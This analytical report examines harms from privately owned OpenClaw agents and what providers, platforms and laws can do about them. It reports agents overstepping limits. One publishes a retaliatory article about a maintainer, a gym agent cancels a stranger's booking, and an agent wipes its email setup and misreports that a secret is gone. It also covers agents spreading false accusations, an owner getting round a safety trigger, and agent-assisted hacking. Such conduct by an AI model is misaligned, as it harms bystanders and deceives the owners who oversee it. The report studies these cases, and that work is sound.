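Matplotlib's own rule was the restraint that worked. It kept the code out, and Shambaugh could apply it without help from the agent's owner, a model provider or a court. But the rule applied only on the project's own pages, and the agent responded to the rejection by publishing the article elsewhere.

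Publicity seems to have had some effect too. The owner came forward after the story had spread widely, Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and the account then went quiet. By then the article had been online for about a week. The owner never revealed their name, which protected their reputation, the only thing publicity could have damaged.

### The cost to volunteers

AI-generated code is a less dramatic but more common burden on open-source projects than an article about a maintainer. PC Gamer described a "tidal wave" of it at matplotlib. Some came from people who copied a chatbot's output, and some from agents that submitted it themselves. Only the agents' submissions are evidence about self-run agents, and there is no reliable count of them.

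Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to prepare a pull request and sends the model 20,000 tokens at each step. At the off-peak price of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the input costs about 30 cents. If the agent makes 20 pull requests a day, its owner pays about $6 a day for input. If a maintainer needs 15 minutes to review each one, reviewing them all takes five hours of unpaid work a day, which the owner has no reason to take into account.

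A rule like matplotlib's saves maintainers time because they can close a request without studying the code. At a minute each, the 20 requests take 20 minutes. But useful contributions from agents also go unread. MJ Rathbun was fairly open about being an agent, but the rule works only if the maintainer can recognise one.

Actuarial Review, a magazine written by volunteer actuaries, considered what would happen if agents began submitting articles to it or drafting professional exams. It expected the profession to identify and discipline the people responsible. Actuaries have a professional body that can do this, but a GitHub account may have no known person behind it.

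Volunteers at Wikipedia had the same problem in March 2026. An account called TomWikiAssist wrote several new articles, including one on long-term bets, and editors who check new pages flagged the writing as machine-made. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the account then disclosed that it was an OpenClaw agent using Claude. Wikipedia forbids using AI to write articles from scratch, so an editor blocked it. Another editor had already silenced it temporarily with a string of text meant to trigger Claude's safety features.

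When the editors questioned the agent a few days later, it posted what it said was its owner's full name. An editor tried the stopping text again, but it failed this time, and the editor found evidence on GitHub that the owner had changed the agent's code since the first attempt. The agent then posted a complaint about the editors' conduct and lost the right to edit even its own discussion page. It continued on its blog, where it wrote "I got interrogated about whether I was real enough" to have chosen its topics (404 Media, *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*).

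The owner, Bryan Jacobs, said he had thought Wikipedia was missing important material that the agent could add. He called the ban an overreaction. According to Gizmodo, he also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. The article in the matplotlib case may likewise have begun with a casual suggestion from the agent's owner, even though it looks like the agent's own retaliation.

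The damage to the encyclopedia was small, and its editors contained it using their existing rules and powers. They worried more about agents that do not identify themselves. On 19 March they reported a second suspected agent, which had edited a range of articles through home internet connections and ignored warnings until it was blocked.

### A gym waiting list and a model's photographs

In August, Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that an Australian named Andrew had asked his OpenClaw agent to book his gym classes. The agent found a way round the booking limits and reserved places months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent discovered that the gym's software did not check who was cancelling a booking, so it removed the person in first place and told Andrew he had moved from fourth to third. He asked it to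 put the other customer back, but it could not.

The Australian government's cyber-security agency, ASD, described the episode as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way its user did not intend (ASD, 2026). It advised people to give agents only low-risk tasks and to have a human review their actions, especially where the agent may affect other people. The advice is sensible, but Andrew's original task sounded very low-risk.

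The evidence for the story is largely Andrew's own account and screenshots of his conversation with the agent. He works for a company that sells AI products, so some readers suspected him of seeking attention. There is also some doubt about which model the agent used. The AI Incident Database's *OpenClaw users* names Claude Opus 4.6, but Steinberger told Information Age that nobody had specified the exact version. He added that the latest models from leading labs usually refuse such actions. That may well be true, but the gym's customers then depend on which model a stranger has picked.

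Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) discussed the gym case alongside incidents in which AI companies' own agents had hacked or deceived during tests. The behaviour is similar, but a company running a test has staff watching and a reputation at stake when it reports the result, while Andrew was a private individual using an agent from his sofa.

Chris Boyd's agent spammed people in his contacts. Another agent, run by a California student named Luo, made him a profile on MoltMatch, a dating site for agents, and screened possible partners without being told to. Luo told AFP that the profile did not show who he really was, according to The Star's *Hot bots* (2026). Anyone who matched with it was also misled.

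A more serious example on the same site was "June Wu", one of its most popular profiles. Taipei Times (2026) reported that the photographs showed June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no AI agent, did not use dating apps and had not given permission. Nobody has established who made the profile or whether an agent chose the pictures, so this case is weaker evidence about self-run agents than Luo's.

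### Fraud and hacking

Criminals use the same free software, but often no one can tell whether one private person was behind an attack. Over about 37 hours in late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw used OpenClaw to attack open-source projects, including some from Microsoft and the software company Datadog. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* linked the campaign to a throwaway account, which could belong to a hobbyist or to a criminal group.

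*Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) describes an amateur attacker, but Claude and OpenAI agents can be company products, so this is not clearly a case of self-run software. In July, suspected Chinese hackers used a system built on Hermes and OpenClaw to take more than 2,500 personnel records from the Taiwanese government, but that looks like the work of an organised group rather than an individual.

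There is little sign yet that agents run by individuals have defrauded people, but cryptocurrency promoters have exploited the publicity around them. Somebody created a RATHBUN coin within two hours of the matplotlib story spreading. Shambaugh thought opportunists were more likely than the agent's owner to have created it.

### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents and observed them directly, whereas news reports depend on who chooses to talk. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and could use email and the chat service Discord, run any command and edit its own instructions. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents, and many deliberately tried to make them misbehave.

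The paper describes eleven cases in which the agents failed. They carried out most requests from people other than their owners if the requests did not look obviously harmful. One handed over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the person asking. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number but then disclosed it in the full text of an email. The personal details were invented for the test.

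In one case, a researcher asked an agent to keep a secret from its owner and to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting single messages, so after the researcher confirmed the request twice, it wiped its own email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still read the email on the provider's website. The owner had to rebuild the agent's email access.

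The result closest to the matplotlib case came after the two weeks ended. A researcher posing as an agent's owner gave it false accusations against a named person and told it to spread them. The agent emailed them to its contacts within minutes. It also tried to post them on Moltbook, but its account was temporarily suspended for an unrelated reason.

Five other attempts failed. The agents refused to forge the sender of an email, alter stored messages or pass harmful instructions to other agents, even after researchers repeatedly reworded the requests. In another test, one agent warned a second that a researcher's requests followed a suspicious pattern, and both became more careful. Agents on both models had successes and failures, and six agents are too few to compare the models.

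The study can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because Shapira and colleagues did not record every unsuccessful attempt. They say they wanted to show which failures were possible. The agents also had unusually broad permissions, and skilled people were trying to trick them. But these people were colleagues with no wish to do real damage, and MJ Rathbun and the gym agent caused harm without any attacker.

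The six agents rarely started anything by themselves and tended to ask for detailed instructions, even when their owners told them to act independently. Faulty scheduling explains part of this, but after an update fixed some of the faults, Shapira and colleagues saw no more initiative without explicit instructions. MJ Rathbun may still have acted alone, because its owner reported telling it to schedule its own work and stop asking questions, the kind of instructions the laboratory agents needed. An owner can therefore be responsible for an agent's independence without having ordered any particular action.

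### How common is serious harm?

By late November 2026, the AI Incident Database had linked five incidents to OpenClaw. Only two, the matplotlib and gym cases, involved a private owner's agent harming somebody else. Two others were the Taiwanese attack and the malicious skills on ClawHub. In the fifth, an agent tried to delete the emails of its own owner, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta.

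Boyd's messages, the Wikipedia agent and the MoltMatch profiles are missing from that list. With them, there are five known cases of harm to outsiders, and none caused physical injury or a large financial loss. If there are, say, 300,000 installations, that is one case per 60,000. But if only one incident in a thousand becomes public, the true number would be 5,000, or one per 60 installations. Nobody knows what share becomes public, so the known cases are compatible with very different rates of harm.

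The share of incidents that become public is probably small. The person who lost first place on the gym's waiting list may have assumed that the booking system had made a mistake. The public learned what happened because Andrew talked about it, more than three months after the date in the database. Most owners would gain nothing by doing the same. A maintainer who receives a bad pull request usually closes it and moves on, and a victim who suspects an agent often can't prove it. Shambaugh was unusual in that he already understood OpenClaw and had time to write a detailed reply on the day the article appeared.

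Other factors can make agents seem more harmful than they are. A story about an agent taking revenge gets far more attention than one about an agent sorting email. Owners may exaggerate an agent's independence to impress people or to avoid blame, as Jacobs's admission suggests. Several of the best-known cases date from the first two months of OpenClaw's popularity, when the software was cruder and reporters were looking for such stories. Models have since improved, which may have made careless harm rarer, but people now give agents more work.

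A few cases show that an ordinary owner with no criminal purpose can set up an agent that harms a stranger and cannot undo the harm. To estimate how often this happens, or whether it is becoming more common, somebody would need to follow a large sample of agents and ask the people they contacted, and no such study exists.

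## Can model providers and online platforms restrain individual owners?

Nobody audited MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, but the large model providers have auditors, lawyers and corporate customers. A provider may lose contracts if its model becomes known for harming people, so it trains the model to refuse some requests and watches for abuse. A hobbyist who connects an agent to Claude or ChatGPT gets much the same model as a bank does, including the refusals. Some of the caution that institutions expect may therefore also limit what private owners' agents do.

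How much market pressure reaches individual owners depends partly on what model providers' corporate customers want. These customers care most about harm to themselves, such as leaked data and lawsuits, so a bank is unlikely to switch providers because a stranger's agent removed somebody from a gym's waiting list.

### What a provider can do

A provider can raise its price, set terms of use, close accounts, check who its customers are, train the model to refuse, and run a safety check on each request. According to *Anthropic*, the OpenClaw framework's guide to using Claude, when Claude Sonnet 5.5 declines an API customer's request under the labels "cyber" or "frontier_llm", the older Sonnet 5 takes over at the same price. OpenClaw accepts this arrangement on the owner's behalf, so a home user gets the safeguard without choosing it, though the task may still continue with the older model.

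A provider sees only the text that the framework sends, so it often can't tell whether an action is harmful. A request to write to ten people looks the same whether they are the owner's friends or strangers who want to be left alone. Owners can also work around some safeguards, as TomWikiAssist's owner seems to have done after Wikipedia's editors used a trigger text to stop the agent.

Providers can also reward owners for verifying their identity. Anthropic removes the five-hour usage limit for verified accounts on its Ultra plan, so these owners can use their agents more heavily.

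The table shows which of these restraints remain when the owner uses an open-weight model.

| Restraint | API model from its developer | Open-weight model on a rented host | Open-weight model at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price | The developer sets it | Hosts compete on it | Hardware and electricity only |
| Terms of use | The developer can enforce them | The host can enforce its own | A licence may set terms, but nobody sees the use |
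| Account bans | Yes | Yes, but other hosts may offer the same model | None |
| Identity checks | Possible | Possible | None |
| Checks on each request | Yes, if the developer runs them | Yes, if the host runs them | Only if the owner installs them |
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes, unless the host offers an altered version | Yes, until someone removes them |

Trained refusals are the only safeguard that comes with a downloaded model. They have some value, since agents running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 refused several harmful requests in *Agents of Chaos*. But anyone with the skill can retrain a model to refuse less and publish it, and other owners can then download it without needing that skill.

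### Anthropic's April cut-off

Anthropic used pricing to restrain self-run agents in April 2026. OpenClaw owners had been running their agents on the usage included in Anthropic's subscriptions, which cost a flat $20 to $200 a month. In an email to subscribers, which one of them posted on Hacker News, Anthropic said the plans would stop covering this use at noon Pacific time on 4 April. The change would apply to OpenClaw first and to other outside frameworks later.

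Owners could still use Claude by paying per token, either with an API key or through a billing option called extra usage. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reported that subscribers got a one-time credit worth a month's fee and up to 30 per cent off prepaid usage.

Anthropic gave capacity as its reason. "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools," said Boris Cherny, the head of its programming tool Claude Code, in Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic designs its own tools to reuse cached prompts as often as possible. A framework that reuses them less would presumably need more computing power for the same work.

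Estimates of the gap between the flat fee and the cost of the tokens vary widely. The Next Web put API charges for a full day of autonomous work at $1,000 to $5,000. In *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an analyst at the research firm Forrester who described himself as a demanding user calculated $25 to $50 a day for his own agent. Over 30 days that is $750 to $1,500, or roughly 4 to 15 times the fee for his Max plan, depending on whether he paid $100 or $200. His figure is probably closer to a busy owner's usage, and The Next Web's may describe extreme cases.

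The analyst found the new cost unacceptable, so the price restrained him. But his agent was writing code, reviewing documents and tidying files, which harmed nobody. The agent that took a stranger's place in the gym queue needed few tokens, so its owner would hardly have noticed the higher price.

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, suspected a competitive motive. He accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own product and then locking out open source. Anthropic's subscriptions did continue to cover its own Claude Code. Anthropic could have had both motives, but neither concerns the safety of people outside the transaction.

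### What applies now

Anthropic soon revised the cut-off. By late April, according to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, OpenClaw was telling owners in its documentation that Anthropic staff had again allowed them to connect through Claude Code. On 14 May Anthropic announced official support for outside frameworks, paid for from a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200. Subscribers objected because the credit bought tokens at full API prices. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* quotes one reply calling the changes "gaslighting".

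The new credit never took effect because Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June, the day it was due to start. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, use through third-party apps still counts towards the ordinary subscription limits. In October the company added monthly API credits to some plans, worth $100 on Max and $200 on Ultra. An owner could presumably spend these on an agent that connects with an API key. The $200 credit would cover the $115 a month that idle heartbeats cost on Claude Opus 5.5 in the earlier example.

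Eight months after the cut-off, subscribers can again run OpenClaw for a flat fee, up to their plan's limits. Hermes owners may still need extra usage credits.

The permission may not last. In its terms for Claude Code, Anthropic forbids outside developers to route requests through a customer's subscription login or to store that login, and says it may enforce this without notice. OpenClaw's main route avoids the problem by running the unmodified Claude Code program on the owner's computer, where that program handles the login. But owners can also paste in a long-lived access token. OpenClaw then sends requests with a Claude Code version number, and if Anthropic rejects that version as too old, OpenClaw retries with the version number given in the rejection. This second route seems harder to reconcile with the terms.

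### Google and OpenAI

VentureBeat reported that Anthropic introduced a technical check early in 2026 meant to keep programs like OpenClaw from using its models through Claude Code. Google followed with a similar step in February, giving the same reason Anthropic would give in April. It cut off people who were using OpenClaw with the Gemini allowance in its programming tool, Antigravity. Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind complained of "malicious usage" that slowed the service for others. VentureBeat noted that Google did not present this as a security matter. Some owners said they had lost their whole Google accounts, but Google said it had closed only their access to Antigravity. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Google readmitted everyone on 27 February but kept the ban and named OpenClaw in it.

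Developers again feared losing their Google accounts in November, after one known as Noah was locked out of Gmail. Google restored his account and blamed a false alarm in its fraud detection, unrelated to Antigravity. By then other developers had said they were afraid to use their Gemini subscriptions. *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* (Copes, 2026) describes the terms that Google published on 1 December. An owner who violates them now loses access only to Antigravity and can appeal.

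The fear of losing years of email and photographs over a hobby probably deterred owners more than any price could. But it was a crude deterrent, because it also frightened people who had followed the rules. Owners who break the new terms risk much less, and the savings still tempt them. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *Google 強調* (2026), reported that many heavy users route their Gemini allowance into OpenClaw to avoid API fees.

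Google now also lets other frameworks run the unmodified Antigravity program, but forbids them to copy its login tokens or share accounts. This is close to Anthropic's position, since both companies tolerate an outside agent as long as their own software sits between it and the model. The provider can add controls to that software later, but it doesn't control what the agent may do on the owner's computer. For example, when OpenClaw works through Claude Code, OpenClaw still decides which actions need approval.

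OpenAI did the opposite on 2 May, four weeks after Anthropic's cut-off, when Sam Altman announced that people could sign in to OpenClaw with a ChatGPT account and use their subscription there. The Next Web's *OpenAI just turned ChatGPT into the backend* priced the combination at $23 a month, $20 for ChatGPT Plus and $3 for a service that hosts OpenClaw. On the day Anthropic announced its separate credit, OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex, its own programming agent.

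OpenAI made this decision after months of publicity about OpenClaw's security flaws and malicious skills. It evidently thought new subscribers were worth the risk to its reputation. It had also hired Steinberger and was helping to fund the foundation, so its interest was unusually strong. Still, if only one provider limits home agents, for cost or safety reasons, it can expect a rival to try to recruit their owners as customers.

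### Did the cut-off push owners to open-weight models?

The Next Web described Claude as the open-source agent community's "engine of choice" before April, but gave no figures. In early December, no Claude model was among the ten that OpenClaw used most on OpenRouter, and nine of those ten came from developers known for open-weight models. The ten accounted for about 8.5 trillion of OpenClaw's 10.5 trillion tokens, so all Claude models combined had at most 19 per cent. No single Claude model had more than about 1.2 per cent.

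Some owners surely left Claude because of the cut-off. On 27 March, when Anthropic was already limiting such use, Hugging Face published *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), which invited owners to switch to open-weight models, either on their own hardware or through its hosting service. Hugging Face profits from the hosting, but its claim that these models usually cost a fraction of the price was fair at the time.

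The December ranking is still poor evidence of the cut-off's effect. Anthropic's subscribers did not go through OpenRouter, so its totals excluded their use even before April. Owners who bought Claude through OpenRouter already paid by the token, and the April decision did not change their price. If a subscriber moved to DeepSeek through OpenRouter, DeepSeek's total rose but Claude's did not fall. Claude subscriptions had also been covering OpenClaw again for months by December.

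New releases explain at least part of the ranking. Tunguz, a venture capitalist who analysed OpenRouter's weekly data, found that use of open-weight models jumps when developers launch new ones, then settles at a higher level than before. Across all of OpenRouter's customers, these models had 69.1 per cent of the tokens he could classify. Most of those customers had no reason to care about Anthropic's rules for OpenClaw. Several of the models now most used with OpenClaw probably did not exist in April. The "1017" in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, for example, looks like a date in October.

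Price also matters, though less clearly than it did. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 now costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. The idle agent with 20,000-token heartbeats, which costs $4.32 a month on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, would cost $2.88 on Haiku. If owners choose mainly on price, Haiku should rise in OpenClaw's ranking over the next few months. For longer prompts, Haiku's price rises fivefold, so an agent with a long history may still be cheaper to run on DeepSeek.

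Free offers could distort the ranking too. Developers sometimes give away a new model for a few weeks to attract users, and agents that run all night can use a huge number of tokens. OpenClaw's most-used model, Step 5 Preview, may have benefited from such an offer, but OpenRouter's totals don't separate free tokens from paid ones.

Our best guess is that the cut-off sped up a change that cheaper and better open-weight models would have brought anyway. Anthropic no longer checked the requests of owners who changed models, so the cut-off, which was meant to save computing power, may have slightly weakened the safeguards on home agents.

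### What platforms can do

An owner who runs a model at home still needs somebody's mail server, chat network or website to reach a stranger, so the companies that run these platforms can limit what an agent does, whichever model it uses.

Google has written the most detailed rule of this kind. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, explains that from 1 February 2027 agents must reach Gmail, Drive and Google's other office programs through Google's own servers, which use MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The Gmail server lets an agent search and read mail and write drafts, but only approved partners' agents can send, reply or forward. If an agent keeps using the older connection, Google will limit its requests more tightly and may block it or suspend the owner's account.

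Limiting an agent to drafts could protect the people it writes to, because a human would have to press send. This is close to the preview that most of the Virginia Tech students wanted. It would not have helped the people in Chris Boyd's contacts, because his agent used iMessage.

Protecting recipients doesn't seem to be Google's main aim, since Anthropic's own connector for Claude can already send email. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, calls the rule a toll gate and reports that from April the heaviest users will pay $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests. The toll would hardly affect a private owner, because an agent that checks the inbox every half hour makes 1,440 requests in 30 days, which would cost 72 cents even at the top rate.

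The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports that business customers were among those who complained that Google's new controls could make agents harder to build. These customers were objecting to a limit that might have protected other people.

Google has not said how the rule applies to hobbyists, though Smith thinks the wording plausibly covers a personal script that feeds an inbox to a model. Enforcement will be difficult. Google can set a 30-day limit on how long an agent keeps an index of someone's mail, but it can't inspect the memory files on an owner's computer. An owner could also use another mail service, or have the agent operate Gmail in a browser as a person would.

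Google's smart-home service has a narrower limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* that since September, some subscribers in the United States have been able to let outside agents, including OpenClaw, control their devices, but not their door locks. This limit mostly protects the owner's household. Google can enforce it without judging the agent or its model, because the connection offers no command for opening a door.

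The code host GitHub has long allowed automated accounts if a human registers them and takes responsibility for what they do. In the matplotlib case that person stayed anonymous, so Scott Shambaugh could not hold anyone to account under GitHub's rule, and only matplotlib's own rule helped him.

Chat services vary in what they let agents do. Google's new server for Google Chat lets agents send messages, unlike its server for Gmail, and Apple's iMessage did not stop Boyd's agent. A platform can also prevent harm by accident. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent could not post false accusations on Moltbook because the account was suspended.

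Web hosts and payment companies can act against a hobbyist's agent, but there seem to be no public figures on how often they do. A host usually removes a page after someone complains, and by then people have read it. A card issuer can cap spending, but that mainly protects the owner. Parekh mentions Amazon, large banks and United Airlines among the companies that now restrict outside agents, so an agent that shops or books travel will face more restrictions than one that only sends messages.

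### Agent identifiers

Most platform rules depend on knowing that a visitor is an agent, and some on knowing whose it is. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers that would let a website or another person recognize an agent, along with monitoring and activity logs. A follow-up, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), proposed giving each running copy of a system an identifier that could link to information such as its safety certificates or whom to contact to shut it down. Shambaugh could have used such a contact on the day the article about him appeared.

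Owners can decline to identify their agents. OpenClaw and Hermes are open-source, so any owner can delete the code that sends an identifier. Google's new rule has the same weakness, because it starts with developers ticking a box to declare that their programs use AI. Google forbids disguising an agent, but it can enforce this only when it detects the disguise.

Owners also have reasons not to disclose that they are running an agent. TomWikiAssist told Wikipedia's editors that it was an agent, and they blocked it. MJ Rathbun was fairly open about being one, and matplotlib closed its request. Under Google's rule, an assistant that identifies itself as one can only write drafts, while an ordinary script can keep sending mail. In each case, an agent can do more if it doesn't identify itself, at least until someone catches it.

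Chan, Kolt and colleagues expected that businesses and other users of identifiers could create demand for them. For that to work with hobbyists, an identified agent would have to get something an anonymous one doesn't, such as permission to send email or a higher request limit. Google already does this for its partners, and could in principle offer the same to an individual who gives a name and accepts responsibility.

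Platforms would then still have to recognise agents that carry no identifier. The second suspected agent on Wikipedia edited through home internet connections, which made it look more like an ordinary volunteer. To keep such agents out completely, a site would have to ask visitors to prove they are human, and many people have good reasons to stay anonymous.

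## Which laws and insurance policies reach a person who runs an agent?

An owner who ignores a platform's rules can still be taken to court. Laws on negligence, defamation and computer misuse apply to individuals as well as companies, whatever the software cost and whoever supplied it. Most newer laws on AI and software, however, exempt private use, free software or small developers.

### Fault when the owner did not give the order

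Section 1714(a) of California's Civil Code, quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. Other American states and English law have similar rules. The victim must show that the agent's owner failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that this kind of harm was foreseeable. The owner can be liable even without having ordered the agent's act. A court would look at what the owner did beforehand, such as which accounts they let the agent use, which approvals they switched off, and how they responded to earlier trouble.

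On this test, the owner in the matplotlib case looks worse than Andrew, whose agent took a stranger's place in a gym queue. The matplotlib owner told an agent to write a blog and stop asking for instructions, and anyone who does that should expect it to publish something harmful eventually. Andrew did ask his agent whether it could move him up the list, but few people would have guessed that it would cancel another customer's booking. Because Andrew's case was in the news, the next owner will find it harder to argue that such an outcome was unforeseeable.

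California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants from using the defence that an AI agent acted by itself. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. The section applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, with no exception for private persons or free software. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and other people's share of the fault.

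The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The victim must still prove negligence or some other wrong, so the prohibition doesn't make owners liable for everything their agents do. In a California court, Andrew could not argue that the agent alone caused the harm, but he could argue that he had no way to foresee it. The two arguments are similar, and judges will have to distinguish between them. A victim could also sue the framework's developer, who would probably blame the settings the owner chose.

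Negligence law leaves out many of the harms that agents have caused so far. Courts usually award damages for injury to people or property, and much less often for annoyance or a purely financial loss, so the person who lost first place on the gym's waiting list would have little to claim.

Defamation law covers damage to reputation but is awkward to apply when a model wrote the statement. In the United States, a private person generally has to prove the defendant was at least negligent about whether the statement was true, while a public figure has to prove the defendant knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. An owner who never read an article cannot have known it was false, though a court might treat a deliberate refusal to look as recklessness. That argument gets stronger if the owner leaves the article online after someone complains. Scott Shambaugh would also have had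 to show the article contained false statements of fact, because an accusation of prejudice may count as opinion.

Laws on computer misuse mostly require intent. America's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act applies only if they know they have no authorisation. Both would cover an owner who tells an agent to break into a website. An owner whose agent finds an unprotected function without being told to look for one has probably committed no crime, although the website's operator might still sue the owner for negligence.

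### Which newer laws exempt hobbyists

The table lists the main AI and software laws that readers might expect to apply to agents run by individuals. The dates for high-risk systems come from White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), which describes the July 2026 amendments.

| Law | Exemption or threshold | Date of application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, transparency duties in Article 50 | Article 2(10): purely personal, non-professional use | 2 August 2026 |
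| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Article 2(10), as above | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Article 2(2): free and open-source software outside a commercial activity | Products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Recitals 15 and 18: software not supplied commercially | 11 September 2026 for reporting duties, 11 December 2027 for most others |
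| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2027 |

The two American laws don't apply to owners or to the developers of agent frameworks. Someone who connects OpenClaw to Claude hasn't trained a model, and neither has the OpenClaw foundation. The laws may still affect the owner's agent indirectly, because they require the largest model developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. This doesn't apply if the owner uses a model from a smaller developer.

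### Personal use under the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, a deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Article 2 exempts individuals from a deployer's obligations when they use AI for "a purely personal non-professional activity". According to guidelines that the European Commission (2026) adopted on 20 July, anyone who regularly gains an economic benefit from an activity is acting professionally, and so is anyone doing freelance work. A plumber whose agent sends out quotes therefore has a deployer's duties, but someone who uses an agent to book gym classes does not.

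The exemption still covers some uses that affect other people. In one of the European Commission's examples, an individual who makes deep fakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) in a personal capacity and posts them on social media doesn't have to label them under the AI Act. But the Commission wrote in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices that criminal activities are never purely personal, even if they bring no economic benefit. If the owner breaks data protection or consumer law, the AI Act exemption remains, but the other law still applies.

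Most duties in the EU AI Act that could help strangers fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system and supplies it under their own name, even for free. Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems from much of the Act but not from Article 50, which requires providers to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The Commission also wants agents to disclose both that they are artificial and "the person on whose behalf they are acting" when, for example, they make bookings or handle correspondence. If a provider can't predict whom an agent will interact with, the agent should identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a human.

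If developers followed this advice, an agent's victims would know whom to complain to. But the guidelines are not binding, and Article 50(1) itself requires only that people be told they are interacting with an AI system. A court could decide that the Commission has added a duty the legislators did not pass. The guidelines also exempt open-source components that are not themselves AI systems. OpenClaw comes without a model, so its developers could argue that it is only a component. Owners could also remove the disclosure, like any other identifier.

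Read literally, the EU AI Act could treat a private owner as a provider. The exemption in Article 2(10) covers only deployers, and a provider can be a natural person who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name, including for their own use. Somebody who connects OpenClaw to a model, writes the agent's personality file and names it has arguably done that. The Commission's examples of systems built for the developer's own use all involve organisations, so regulators seem unlikely to act against hobbyists on this reading.

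### Who answers for defective free software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, so a person injured by defective software can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court must presume the defect or the link if it is likely to exist and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

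Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion probably covers the OpenClaw foundation, which sells nothing. Nous Research is less likely to qualify because it sells subscriptions. A product can count as commercial even if the customer pays nothing, and a court may regard free downloads as part of the subscription business.

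If the directive does apply to Hermes, an owner's carelessness will not reduce what Nous Research owes to someone else who is harmed. Article 13 reduces a manufacturer's liability only for the fault of the injured person or someone for whom that person is responsible. If an owner switched off a safeguard and a defect in Hermes led the agent to delete a friend's photographs, the friend could still claim the whole loss from Nous Research. This would give the company a reason to make safeguards harder to switch off.

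The owner is not liable under the directive. Its definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, but "putting into service" means first use in the course of a commercial activity. The directive also covers only death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes; and the loss or corruption of private data. A false article, hundreds of unwanted messages or a lost place in a queue would not qualify. The directive leaves national negligence and defamation law in place for such cases.

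The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) concerns security before anything goes wrong. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to supply commercial software without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with a "secure by default configuration". OpenClaw's current defaults, with no sandbox and no approvals, would be hard to justify under that standard. But the manufacturer's duties don't cover software it does not monetise, and regular releases or financial support from companies don't in themselves make a project commercial.

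The foundation may instead count as an open-source software steward, a new category for organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. As the European Commission explains, stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Article 64(10) exempts them from fines for breaching these duties. Volunteers who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for have no duties.

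Hermes may again differ, because its supply could count as commercial. One of Recital 15's examples of commercial supply is a software platform that the manufacturer uses to make money from other services, which seems very similar to a free framework with a paid subscription for models. If regulators agree, Nous Research will have to supply Hermes with secure defaults, and private owners who download it will get them too, though they could still change the settings. These exemptions also give developers a reason to stay non-commercial, and so to offer weaker defaults than a company legally could.

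### How China treated OpenClaw

China's authorities acted against OpenClaw by name within weeks of its becoming popular. In March 2026, government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing it on office computers, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Several of these organizations told staff to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. In some cases the ban extended to personal phones connected to the employer's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Parashuraman's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify them.

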